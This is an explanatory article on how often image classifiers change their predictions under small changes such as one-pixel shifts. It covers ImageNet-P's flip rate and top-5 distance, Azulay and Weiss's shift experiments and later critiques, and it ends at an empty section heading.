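# How stable image classifiers are under small changes: perturbation sequences, one-pixel shifts and adjacent video frames

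## What does it mean for a prediction to flip?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "toucan" or "fire engine". Researchers usually judge it by how often the name is right. They can also check whether it returns the same name after a change too small for a person to notice, such as moving the picture one pixel to the left. Sometimes the prediction flips, meaning that the classifier's top-ranked class changes between the two versions of the image, whether or not either answer is right. Stability is the tendency to give the same answer to nearly identical images, even if that answer is wrong.

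Most experiments on flips use ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted into more than 20,000 categories. An annual competition from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of those categories and about 1.2 million of the photographs. A classifier built for this task outputs one score per category for each picture. A standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The category with the highest score is the top class, and the five highest-scoring categories, in order, make up the top-5 list.

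The competition scored entries by top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose correct category is not among the classifier's top five classes. Top-1 error is the share whose top class is wrong. Allowing five classes helps make up for the fact that each photograph has only one label, even if it contains several things. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that labelling every object in a million photographs would have been very expensive. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may therefore have only the label "sofa". If the prediction changes from "sofa" to a breed of dog, it counts as a flip even though both names fit the picture.

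The competition's winning top-5 error, which is measured without showing a classifier the same picture twice, fell quickly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports an error of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet), 3.57% in 2015 (ResNet) and 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained person.

### The parts of a convolutional network

AlexNet, ResNet and the other classifiers in the early experiments are convolutional neural networks. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, so one kernel may respond to vertical edges and another to a furry texture.

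The sums from one kernel, arranged by the positions where the network computed them, form a feature map, which shows roughly where a pattern occurs in the picture. The next layer runs its own kernels over the previous layer's feature maps, so it detects combinations of those patterns.

Downsampling shrinks a feature map by keeping only every second (or nth) value along each side. This saves computation and lets later kernels cover more of the original picture. The VGG networks of 2014 downsample five times, so a picture 224 pixels wide becomes a map 7 values wide. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) attribute much of the sensitivity to shifts to downsampling.

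Pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with one number, either the largest value in it (max-pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Most pooling layers move their window two steps at a time, so they also downsample. ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of ResNet, averages each final feature map to a single number, and a last layer turns those numbers into the 1,000 scores.

### Near-ties and score changes

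Suppose a network scores a photograph 9.10 for "Siberian husky" and 9.00 for "malamute", with everything else far behind. The probabilities are then about 52% and 48%, and the top class is "Siberian husky". If shifting the photograph by one pixel lowers the husky score by 0.06 and raises the malamute score by 0.06, the scores become 9.04 and 9.06, and the prediction flips to "malamute". The same change in scores would not flip the prediction for a photograph whose top class led by 5 points. The network divides the space of possible images among 1,000 classes, and the first photograph lies close to the border between two of them.

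Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, put this into an inequality that holds for any classifier of this kind. Write γ for the margin, the lead of the top score over the runner-up on the original image, and Δ for the list of changes in all the scores. If the prediction flips, then

$$\gamma \;\le\; |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + \max_{j \ne \text{top}} |\Delta_j| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2 .$$

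For a prediction to flip, the change in the leader's score plus the largest change in any rival's score must be at least as large as the lead. In the husky example, the lead is 0.10 and the two changes add up to 0.12. A small lead makes a flip possible but not certain, since both scores may rise together.

A change that looks tiny in the picture can move the scores a long way, so flips are not always harmless near-ties. Kalita and Singh tested four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories. Brightening the images by a tenth moved them about twice as far from the originals, in summed pixel differences, as mild JPEG compression did (19.1 against 9.3), but it flipped only 2.8% of predictions, while compression flipped 21.7%. Because of a similar concern about near-ties, Azulay and Weiss recorded how far the top class's probability moved as well as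 whether the top class changed. In one of their examples, a one-pixel shift made the score of the correct class drop abruptly.

### Three kinds of robustness

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) separated stability from two other properties that are also called robustness. Let f be the classifier and x an image with correct label y, drawn from a distribution D. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that f classifies correctly, is P(f(x) = y).

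Corruption accuracy is the share of visibly degraded images (noise, blur, weather, compression) that the classifier gets right. For a set C of corruptions c it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right].$$

In their tests, Gaussian noise raised AlexNet's top-1 error from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6% across five noise strengths.

Perturbation robustness concerns changes ε that are small and that nobody designed to fool the classifier:

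$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x)\big)\right].$$

This formula defines stability, and one minus its value is the chance of a flip. Hendrycks and Dietterich estimate that chance with a "flip probability", which they then divide by AlexNet's flip probability.

Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change δ that an attacker can find within a budget b:

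$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p < b}\; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

Because the minimum is outside the probability, this formula literally describes one δ added to every image. Attacks usually look for a separate δ for each image, so the minimum should be inside the probability. Azulay and Weiss fixed a one-pixel change in advance instead of searching for one, and counted how often it altered the prediction.

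The formulas for corruption accuracy and adversarial robustness compare the classifier's prediction with the label y, whereas the formula for perturbation robustness compares it with f(x), the classifier's own prediction for the unperturbed image. Researchers can therefore count flips on unlabelled photographs. The consistency score in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) doesn't need labels either, because it compares the predictions for two shifted copies of the same image.

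The measures give different numbers for the same network. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports results for XCiT-Small, a transformer, which is a newer type of network than a convolutional one. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0%. It kept its top class on 91.4% of images after a random whole-pixel shift in which pixels leaving one edge re-entered at the opposite one. Accuracy was 70.9% when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every such shift on a grid. On at least 9.4% of images (91.4% minus 82.0%), the network gave the same wrong answer before and after the random shift.

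### One hundred pairs

Accuracy doesn't measure how often predictions flip. In a made-up example, a classifier labels 100 photographs, then labels them again after each has been shifted by one pixel.

| Answers to the two versions | Pairs | Right on original | Right on shifted | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong, then right | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
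| Both wrong, same answer | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 | 16 |

The shift flipped 16 of the 100 predictions, but accuracy is 75% on both the originals and the shifted copies, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that the shift had no effect. Five predictions changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, which cancel out in the accuracy figures. The other six changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect the number of errors.

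This cancelling happens in real measurements. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, asked a model that combines vision and language 64 yes-or-no questions about images, then asked them again after shuffling the order in which the model receives the pieces of each image. The model got 50 right each time, but four answers had changed, two from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. On a larger set of 192 questions, shuffling lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points on average and changed 4.69% of the answers. Shuffling internal pieces is a different operation from shifting a picture, but in both cases the change in accuracy equals the gains minus the losses. The last row of the table is empty when the only choices are "yes" and "no", though it need not be with 1,000 classes.

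Accuracy limits how many predictions can flip. Each image has a single label, so two different predictions cannot both be correct, and every flip includes at least one error. If a classifier is 75% accurate on both versions of 100 images, it makes 50 errors in total, and anywhere from 0 to 50 predictions can flip. At 98% accuracy on both, at most 4 can flip. A very accurate classifier can therefore flip on only a few images, which is one reason to expect accuracy and stability to improve together.

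A classifier can be stable without being accurate. A program that labels every picture "dog" never flips. On a test with ten equally common categories, it would be right 10% of the time, and the table would have 10 pairs in the top row and 90 in the row for the same wrong answer. Its perturbation robustness would be 1, the highest possible score, and its accuracy would stay at 10% even if the pictures were corrupted or attacked. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such a classifier "trivially perturbation-robust".

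A classifier can give stable answers and still often be wrong. Kalita and Singh tested a ResNet-18 on retinal scans in four diagnostic categories. It kept its answer in 91.3% of comparisons across six mild alterations, although one of them left these particular images unchanged. It classified only 62.9% of the scans correctly.

Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a case in which keeping the same answer is the mistake. Some classifiers of handwritten digits first turn every pixel fully black or fully white, which protects them against small changes in grey level. An attacker can then alter a "one" so that a person reads it as a "four" while the classifier still receives the same black-and-white image. A stability test therefore relies on the assumption that the change did not alter the true category. This assumption seems safe enough for a one-pixel shift, and Azulay and Weiss report that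 people could not see the difference between their paired images.

### Why flips matter

Stability is no merit in itself, but flips are still worth counting because, as the ceiling above suggests, a flip exposes an error without anyone having to label the picture. In practice, though, flips are a less reliable warning than this implies. Kalita and Singh ranked predictions by how likely they were to be right in two ways, by how often the answer survived mild alterations and by the probability the network gave its top class. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random correct prediction above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, survival scored 0.700 and the network's probability scored 0.876. The inequality on margins suggests why, since a flip depends partly on a lead that is already visible in the original scores.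 Consistency checks did add information under some kinds of image noise and against adversarial attacks, where the network's confidence is itself misleading.

One reason to care about flips, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich, is that erratic predictions undermine user trust. A person who sees the label change while the picture looks the same has good reason to doubt both labels. Flips matter more when a system acts on single images. Kalita and Singh mention a radiology triage tool and an inspection camera, each of which must decide image by image whether to act or to pass the case to a person. A vehicle that classified every camera frame separately would face a similar decision many times a second, and its average accuracy over thousands of frames would matter little if the prediction flipped on the frame that determined whether it braked.

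Other software can depend on a classifier's stability. Some methods for explaining a decision blur parts of a picture and measure how the class score changes. Feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly excite some part of a network, and style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, both adjust an image in many small steps guided by a network's response. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that if perturbations easily change that response, they could misdirect or destabilise such procedures. An explanation method would then attribute a drop in score to the blurred patch when almost any small disturbance might have caused it.

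## How does ImageNet-P measure flips?

ImageNet-P is a collection of altered photographs that researchers use to estimate how often a classifier's predictions flip. Hendrycks and Dietterich published it in 2019 together with ImageNet-C, which tests accuracy on corrupted images. They made ten sequences from each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which networks do not see during training. Each sequence has more than 30 frames of the same photograph under one kind of small change, or perturbation.

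Two of the ten perturbations add noise. Gaussian noise can appear in pictures taken in low light, and shot noise is electronic noise that arises because light comes in discrete units. Motion blur imitates a fast-moving camera, and zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards the object. Snow and brightness represent weather and daylight. The other four change the geometry: translate slides the picture, rotate turns it, scale changes its size, and tilt imitates a slightly different viewpoint.

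A noise sequence begins with the clean photograph, and every later frame is that photograph plus a little random noise. In the other eight kinds of sequence, each frame is a slightly changed copy of the frame before it. A translate sequence, for example, shows the photograph sliding from right to left one pixel at a time. The steps are so small that the last frame is still a clear picture.

At 31 frames per sequence, ImageNet-P has more than 15 million pictures. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million, with 75 versions of each photograph (15 corruptions at five strengths). Hendrycks and Dietterich limited ImageNet-P to ten perturbations to keep its size down. They also made smaller editions from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories and pictures 64 pixels wide.

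Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training networks on ImageNet-P's ten perturbations and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles changes it wasn't trained on. Earlier experiments had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily handle other types well. Researchers can tune their methods on four extra perturbations: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and shear, which slants the picture.

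The rules allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with the usual random cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that cropping overlaps with the translate perturbation. A network trained on random crops has already seen its training pictures in many positions, so translate is a less novel test for it than snow.

### Frames inside video files

According to the README for Hendrycks and Dietterich's project, "ImageNet-P sequences are MP4s not GIFs". MP4 files normally hold compressed video. To save space, an encoder discards fine detail and stores many frames as differences from their neighbours. The README doesn't give the encoding method or compression strength, so it's unclear how much compression changes the frames beyond the perturbation itself.

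Compression could raise or lower the flip count. Blocky distortions that vary from frame to frame would add flips, as JPEG compression did in Kalita and Singh's test, while an encoder that smoothed away faint noise would prevent some.

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022), researchers pointed a camera at a static scene and counted the objects that YOLOv5, a program that locates objects in pictures, detected correctly in each frame. When they took frames directly from the camera instead of from compressed video, the largest variation in the count fell from 17.4% to 13.0% on one measure and from 19.0% to 17.4% on another. Compression therefore caused some of the instability in that setting, but most of it remained without compression.

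Comparing networks on the same ImageNet-P files is still reasonable, because they all receive the same compressed images. However, a flip probability from the translate files is harder to attribute to the one-pixel shift alone.

### Which frames to compare

The flip probability is the share of compared frame pairs on which the top class differs. Suppose there are m sequences for perturbation p, each with n frames. For the eight perturbations that build up gradually, let $F_i$ be the number of times a classifier f changes its top class from one frame to the next in sequence i. Its flip probability is

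$$\mathrm{FP}_p^f=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F_i}{n-1}.$$

A sequence of n frames has n − 1 adjacent pairs, so each fraction is the share of pairs in one sequence that flipped. The formula averages those shares over all m sequences. For the two noise perturbations, $F_i$ instead counts the later frames whose top class differs from that of the clean first frame.

ImageNet-P compares each noise frame with the clean photograph instead of the previous frame because noise frames have no natural order. Each one is a separate noisy copy of the photograph, so frame 12 is no closer to frame 11 than to frame 25. Two neighbouring frames are also both noisy. If their noise is independent and equally strong, the difference between them is typically √2 times the difference between either one and the clean photograph, or about 41% larger.

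For gradual perturbations, ImageNet-P compares each frame with the one before it, so each comparison tests a single small change. Comparing each frame with the first would test larger changes, because by frame 31 of a translate sequence the picture has moved 30 pixels, which a person would easily notice.

The choice greatly affects the result. Suppose a classifier gives only two answers, A and B, over 31 frames. The last column of this table shows a harder variant that Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest for gradual perturbations, which compares each frame with the one two places ahead.

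| Predictions over 31 frames | Adjacent frames | Against the first frame | Two frames apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for 16 frames, then B for 15 | 1/30 | 15/30 | 2/29 |
| A and B in strict alternation | 30/30 | 15/30 | 0/29 |
| A on the first frame, B on the other 30 | 1/30 | 30/30 | 1/29 |

Comparing every frame with the first does not distinguish a single lasting change from constant flickering. Comparing adjacent frames does, but it gives little weight to a slow drift. A classifier that stopped recognizing the object halfway through and never recovered would have a flip probability of only 1/30. The third row shows the weakness of relying on one reference frame. If the top two labels for the clean photograph are nearly tied and any noise changes the prediction, all 30 comparisons count as flips even though the classifier gives every noisy frame the same label.

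Comparing frames two steps apart doubles the size of the change, which usually makes flips more likely, but it misses the flips when predictions strictly alternate between two classes. For noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich made the test harder by adding more noise instead.

### Dividing by AlexNet

Some perturbations in the set are much stronger than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by AlexNet's flip probability on the same sequences. They call the result the flip rate, and its average over the ten perturbations is the mean flip rate, or mFR:

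$$\mathrm{FR}_p^f=\frac{\mathrm{FP}_p^f}{\mathrm{FP}_p^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mFR}^f=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{p}\mathrm{FR}_p^f .$$

Researchers usually write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. A flip rate of 44 means that the network's predictions flip 44% as often as AlexNet's, not that 44% of them flip. Multiplying the flip rate by AlexNet's flip probability gives the network's own flip probability, as in the last column here.

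| Perturbation | AlexNet's flip probability | ResNet-50's flip rate | ResNet-50's flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65% | 59 | 14.0% |
| Shot noise | 30.06% | 58 | 17.4% |
| Motion blur | 9.30% | 64 | 6.0% |
| Zoom blur | 5.94% | 72 | 4.3% |
| Snow | 11.93% | 63 | 7.5% |
| Brightness | 4.89% | 62 | 3.0% |
| Translate | 11.01% | 44 | 4.8% |
| Rotate | 13.10% | 52 | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.05% | 57 | 4.0% |
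| Scale | 23.53% | 48 | 11.3% |

These are 2019 measurements of networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. In the translate sequences, ResNet-50 changed its answer on about 4.8% of one-pixel steps, or roughly 1.45 times over 30 steps. AlexNet changed its answer 3.3 times over the same number of steps. Both figures are averages over all photographs, so they don't show whether the flips are spread across most photographs or concentrated in a few. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between 15.6% of adjacent frames in the scale sequences, or 4.7 times over 30 steps.

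ResNet-50 flipped less often on brightness than on translate (3.0% against 4.8%). Its flip rate is still higher on brightness (62 against 44) because AlexNet was also fairly steady under changes in brightness.

AlexNet's flip probabilities also determine how much each perturbation counts in the mFR. If a network's flip probability on brightness falls by one percentage point, its flip rate on brightness falls by 1/4.89, or 20 points, and its mFR falls by 2.0 points. The same one-point improvement on shot noise lowers the mFR by only 0.33 points. A network that flipped one point less on brightness and three points more on shot noise would get a better mFR despite a higher average flip probability.

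Gaussian noise, shot noise and scale would dominate a plain average, since they account for 55% of the sum of AlexNet's ten flip probabilities. The strength of each perturbation was also a design decision, and fainter shot noise would have produced fewer flips. Dividing by a baseline makes the score less dependent on those decisions.

The weights may matter less in practice than one would expect from the arithmetic. Hendrycks and Dietterich give flip rates for seven networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-50. Converting these rates back into probabilities and taking plain averages puts the networks in the same order as mFR does. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0 and a plain average of about 7.9%, compared with a plain average of 14.0% for AlexNet.

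### The top-5 distance

A flip concerns only the top class, but some programs show users several suggestions. For these programs, Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the top-5 distance, which measures how far the five most likely classes move in the ranking between two frames.

To calculate it, list the top five classes in the first frame and find the place of each one in the second frame's ranking. Treat any place below fifth as sixth. Then count how many places each class has moved, and add up the five numbers. If σ(i) is the new place of the class that was i-th, the distance is

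$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big|\,i-\min(\sigma(i),\,6)\,\big| .$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich write this as a double sum that counts the places one at a time, which gives the same result. Most of the following cases are theirs.

| What happens to the first frame's top five | New places | Places moved | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Fifth drops out of the list | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
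| First and second swap | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| First falls to third | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 4 |
| A new class takes first place | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 5 |
| The order reverses | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 4 | 12 |
| All five drop out | all below 5 | 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 |

The measure treats every place below fifth as sixth, so it penalizes a class the same for dropping from fifth to 400th as for dropping from fifth to sixth. This makes sense if users see only five suggestions, because the class disappears from their list either way.

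Because the sum covers only the first frame's top five, the distance can depend on the order of the frames. If a class from far down the ranking moves into first place and pushes each of the original top five down one place, the distance is 5. If the frames are reversed, that class drops out of the top five, which counts as 5 places, and the other four each move up one, so the distance is 9.

This score gives flips no special weight. Swapping first and second place changes the prediction, but it scores 2, the same as swapping fourth and fifth, which few users would care about. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention an alternative that covers all 1,000 classes and gives the class in place n a weight of 1/n. Under that formula, swapping first and second place scores 0.75, about 33 times the 0.0225 for swapping fourth and fifth.

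ImageNet-P compares the network's rankings of classes rather than using its probabilities directly. One network may give its top class 99% and another 60% even if both are right equally often, so a change in probability would not mean the same thing for both. Rankings avoid this problem but lose the size of the change, so a swap between two nearly tied classes counts as much as one between classes that were far apart.

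The remaining steps are the same as for the flip rate. Researchers average the distance over all compared pairs, again using the first frame as the reference for noise, and divide by AlexNet's average, which ranged from 1.19 on brightness to 5.76 on shot noise. The mean of the ten ratios is the mT5D. ResNet-18's average distance on scale sequences was 3.6 per step, close to the distance recorded when the leading class falls to third place.

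ResNet-50 had an mFR of 58.0 and an mT5D of 78.3, so compared with AlexNet it reduced flips by 42% but movement in the top five by only 22%. This may be because the classes ranked fourth to sixth often have very low and very similar scores, so they swap places easily even when the top class is unlikely to change.

### Scores since 2019

Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, reported an mFR of 27.8 and an mT5D of 52.9 for a very large convolutional network trained on about a billion Instagram pictures. Both were the best published results at the time by a wide margin. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, reported 29.2 and 49.8 for RepLKNet-31B, a convolutional network with unusually large kernels. Relative to AlexNet, the predictions of Orhan's network therefore flipped less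 often than RepLKNet's, but the order of RepLKNet's top five predictions was more stable.

Small differences between such scores are weak evidence that one network is steadier than another. Chen and colleagues list ResNet-50 with the familiar mFR of 58.0 but an mT5D of 82.0, which is 3.7 points worse than Hendrycks and Dietterich's figure. In the same table, RepLKNet's mT5D is only 0.4 points better than that of ViT-L/16, a large transformer. That gap is much smaller than the discrepancy between the two ResNet-50 measurements.

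A current best score is hard to name because the project's own leaderboard covers only ResNet-50 and the repository was last updated in August 2022. The leaderboard's best entry is an mFR of 37.4 for AugMix, a training method that mixes several altered copies of each picture. Having to classify 15 million frames may have discouraged some researchers from using ImageNet-P, but that is about four times as many images as ImageNet-C requires, and the difference alone would hardly stop a large laboratory.

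Researchers still use the dataset. Bastola, Paudel and colleagues (2024) used it in *RobustFormer* to test transformers that separate coarse image structure from fine detail. The supplement to the conference version, *RobustFormer* (2026), lists the same ten perturbations. However, their score is an "absolute" mean flip probability, which is not divided by AlexNet's. It was 13.4% for the standard transformer they started from and 12.2% for their best version.

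Mistaking that 12.2 for an mFR would make the network seem far steadier than RepLKNet, whose mFR is 29.2. Comparing it with the 7.9% calculated above for ResNet-50 would also be risky, since the frames, image preparation and pairs compared would all have to match. The safest comparison is the one within the paper, where the new design reduced flips by 1.2 percentage points, or about 9%. Even Hendrycks and Dietterich used a mean flip probability for one experiment on Tiny ImageNet, so readers have to check which score a paper reports.

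*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models on images altered by cyclic shifts, rotations, changes in size and added text. Its "Instance Flip Rate" is the share of altered images whose answer differs from the answer to the original. Unlike ImageNet-P's flip rate, it is a probability with no AlexNet baseline. It always compares altered images with the original, which ImageNet-P does only for noise.

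The same work has a second score, "Image Vulnerability", which is the share of original images for which at least one alteration changes the answer. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose each image is altered in 30 ways and 5% of all answers change. If the flips occurred at random, about 79% of images would be vulnerable, because the chance that an image's answer stays the same under all 30 alterations is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. If the flips were concentrated on as few images as possible, only 5% would be vulnerable. ImageNet-P's flip probability cannot distinguish these cases, although one could calculate a similar vulnerability score from its sequences.

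Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, define a label-change rate for 44 classifiers tested on nine types of corruption. They divide flips into correct answers lost, wrong answers corrected and wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers. They note that the overall rate and the accuracy on both versions of the images do not fully determine this division. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, accuracy was 75% before and after the shift, and 16 predictions flipped. Those totals could come from a classifier that only replaced 16 wrong answers with other wrong answers, or from one that lost eight correct answers and gained eight others.

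## How often does a one-pixel shift change a prediction?

In ImageNet-P's translate sequences, ResNet-50 changed its top class on about 4.8% of one-pixel steps. Azulay and Weiss studied the same question in 2018 with a simpler experiment; their figures here come from the 2019 journal version. They took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set, made two versions of each that differed by a one-pixel shift, and gave both to networks that others had trained.

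The tests used six networks from two software libraries. VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 came from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 came from PyTorch. VGG16 and ResNet-50 appear twice, with different trained weights.

### Four one-pixel changes

These networks take images of a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs come in many sizes. Azulay and Weiss used this difference to make their image pairs in four ways.

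As in the usual training procedure, the crop protocol picks a random square of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. It makes the second picture by moving the square one pixel diagonally. The embedding protocol shrinks the whole photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, places this small copy at a random position on a black background, then moves it by one pixel. A variant fills the background with weighted averages of nearby picture pixels, a simple form of inpainting. The last protocol keeps the small copy in place on the black background and enlarges it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels wide, so it tests a small change in scale rather than a shift.

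Moving the crop keeps the pictures similar to those in training, but it cuts away part of the photograph, and the two versions differ slightly at the edges. Embedding keeps the whole photograph in both versions but adds an unusual border. Azulay and Weiss note that some ImageNet photographs already have black borders. They also report that, under all four protocols, people could recognize the objects as easily as in the original photographs.

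### Flips and probability changes

Azulay and Weiss counted flips and also calculated the mean absolute change, which is how far the probability of the original top class moves on average. If $c_i$ is the top class for the first version $x_i$ of photograph i, and $x_i'$ is the second version, then over N photographs

$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,p_{c_i}(x_i')-p_{c_i}(x_i)\,\big| .$$

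Each measure makes up for a weakness of the other. Like ImageNet-P's rankings, a flip count doesn't depend on how confident a network tends to be, but it can't distinguish a small change in probability from a large one. In the earlier husky example, the prediction flipped although the husky's probability fell only from 52.5% to 49.5%. If another network's probability for its top class fell from 95% to 55%, the prediction wouldn't flip, but the absolute change would be 0.40.

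The table shows the results for two of the protocols, with the Keras versions in brackets.

| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, moving the crop | 6.2% (5%) | 6.1% (14%) | 6.8% |
| Flips, small copy on black | 18% (11%) | 20% (29%) | 19% |
| Mean absolute change, moving the crop | 0.038 (0.027) | 0.040 (0.058) | 0.045 |
| Mean absolute change, small copy on black | 0.060 (0.030) | 0.086 (0.093) | 0.079 |

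The highest flip rates across all networks and protocols approach 30%, and they come from the least stable networks on small embedded copies of photographs. When only the crop moved, the three PyTorch networks changed their predictions on 6 to 7% of photographs, which is close to the ImageNet-P result.

The differences among the PyTorch networks are too small to rank them, because a rate of 6% measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points. The differences between libraries are much larger. Under the crop protocol, the Keras ResNet-50 changed its prediction more than twice as often as the PyTorch one, so a rate measured on one trained network doesn't necessarily apply to others with the same architecture.

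Near-ties alone cannot explain the mean absolute changes. If every flip by the PyTorch ResNet-50 under the crop protocol had involved a change as small as the one in the husky example, the flipped photographs would have contributed less than 0.002 to the model's mean of 0.040. The rest must come from larger changes, but the average doesn't show whether these occurred on photographs that flipped or on ones that kept their top class.

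### The size of the embedded copy

Azulay and Weiss then varied the size of the copy inside the frame. When the copy was close to 220 pixels, nearly filling the frame for most of the networks, a one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the top class about 10% of the time. Near 100 pixels, the top class changed about 30% of the time for the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss attribute the increase to the small copies being unlike the training pictures.

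A one-pixel shift is also larger relative to the objects in a smaller copy. One pixel is 1% of the width of a 100-pixel copy but only 0.45% of the width of a 220-pixel copy. Smaller copies contain less detail, which may leave the network less confident and closer to a tie between classes. In an appendix, Azulay and Weiss report that low-confidence predictions flip more often, although a photograph's similarity to the training set predicted flips better than confidence did.

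### The dispute over embedding

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, objected that embedding creates a mismatch between training and testing. The networks were trained on full-sized pictures, so a small copy on a black background is already a large change before it is shifted. As evidence, they cited Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks become more stable as the copy approaches full size.

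Gu and colleagues trained 12 architectures to sort video frames into 23 categories, once from scratch and once from ImageNet-pretrained weights, which gave 24 networks. They shifted each picture by moving only the crop, so no empty space appeared. More accurate networks were also more stable under these shifts, which contradicted the 2018 conclusion that modern networks are less shift-invariant than older ones.

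Their score is the share of pictures classified correctly before the shift that the network still classifies correctly afterward. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, 70 of the 75 correct answers stayed correct, for a score of 93%. Unlike a flip count, the score leaves out 11 of the 16 flips, because the network was already wrong on those pictures. The networks pretrained on ImageNet were also more accurate (83.9% to 88.7%) than those trained from scratch (72.5% to 80.4%), so part of the correlation may reflect the extra training data.

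Azulay and Weiss answer this kind of criticism in the journal version of their paper, though they don't name Gu and colleagues. They distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if it has seen nothing similar. One example is a classifier that uses only a picture's power spectrum, which records how strong its coarse and fine patterns are but not where they lie. A partially invariant system gives stable answers only for patterns that resemble its training pictures. An unfamiliar black border would not affect a fully invariant system, so they conclude that the networks they tested are not fully invariant.

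That conclusion holds, and embedding tests it better than cropping does, because moving a whole copy of the image across a plain black background changes only its position. Moving a crop also brings in new content at one edge, so even a fully invariant system could reasonably change its prediction. But a network can fail the embedding test and still be fairly stable on the pictures its users give it. The crop results are more relevant for judging that stability, and the 30% figure would be misleading.

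The problem remains despite Gu and colleagues' objection, since the PyTorch networks still changed their predictions on 6 to 7% of photographs under the crop protocol. Azulay and Weiss found rates approaching 30% for the photographs least like the training set, even when only the crop moved.

In the journal version's results, whether newer networks are less stable depends heavily on which library's weights one tests. Among the Keras networks, ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG16 (75.9% against 71.5%), but its predictions flipped almost three times as often under both protocols in the table. Among the PyTorch networks, there is hardly any difference.

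Later measurements support Gu and colleagues on this point. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved only the crop because this imitates a slight turn of the camera. They used 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed inside every possible crop, so no prediction could change because the object had been cut off. A random one-pixel shift changed the top class on 5.5% of photographs for ResNet-50, 3.9% for ConvNeXt-T and 2.1% for ConvNeXt-L. The two ConvNeXt models are newer convolutional networks and are also more accurate, at 78.3% for ConvNeXt-T and 83.5% for ConvNeXt-L, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50.

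Shifman and Weiss also looked for instability that doesn't show up in the top class. They used each network's internal features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. For ResNet-50, a one-pixel shift changed the closest match 24% of the time, over four times as often as it changed the class. An image search program that uses the network would therefore be affected by many changes that don't count as class flips.

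### Longer shifts

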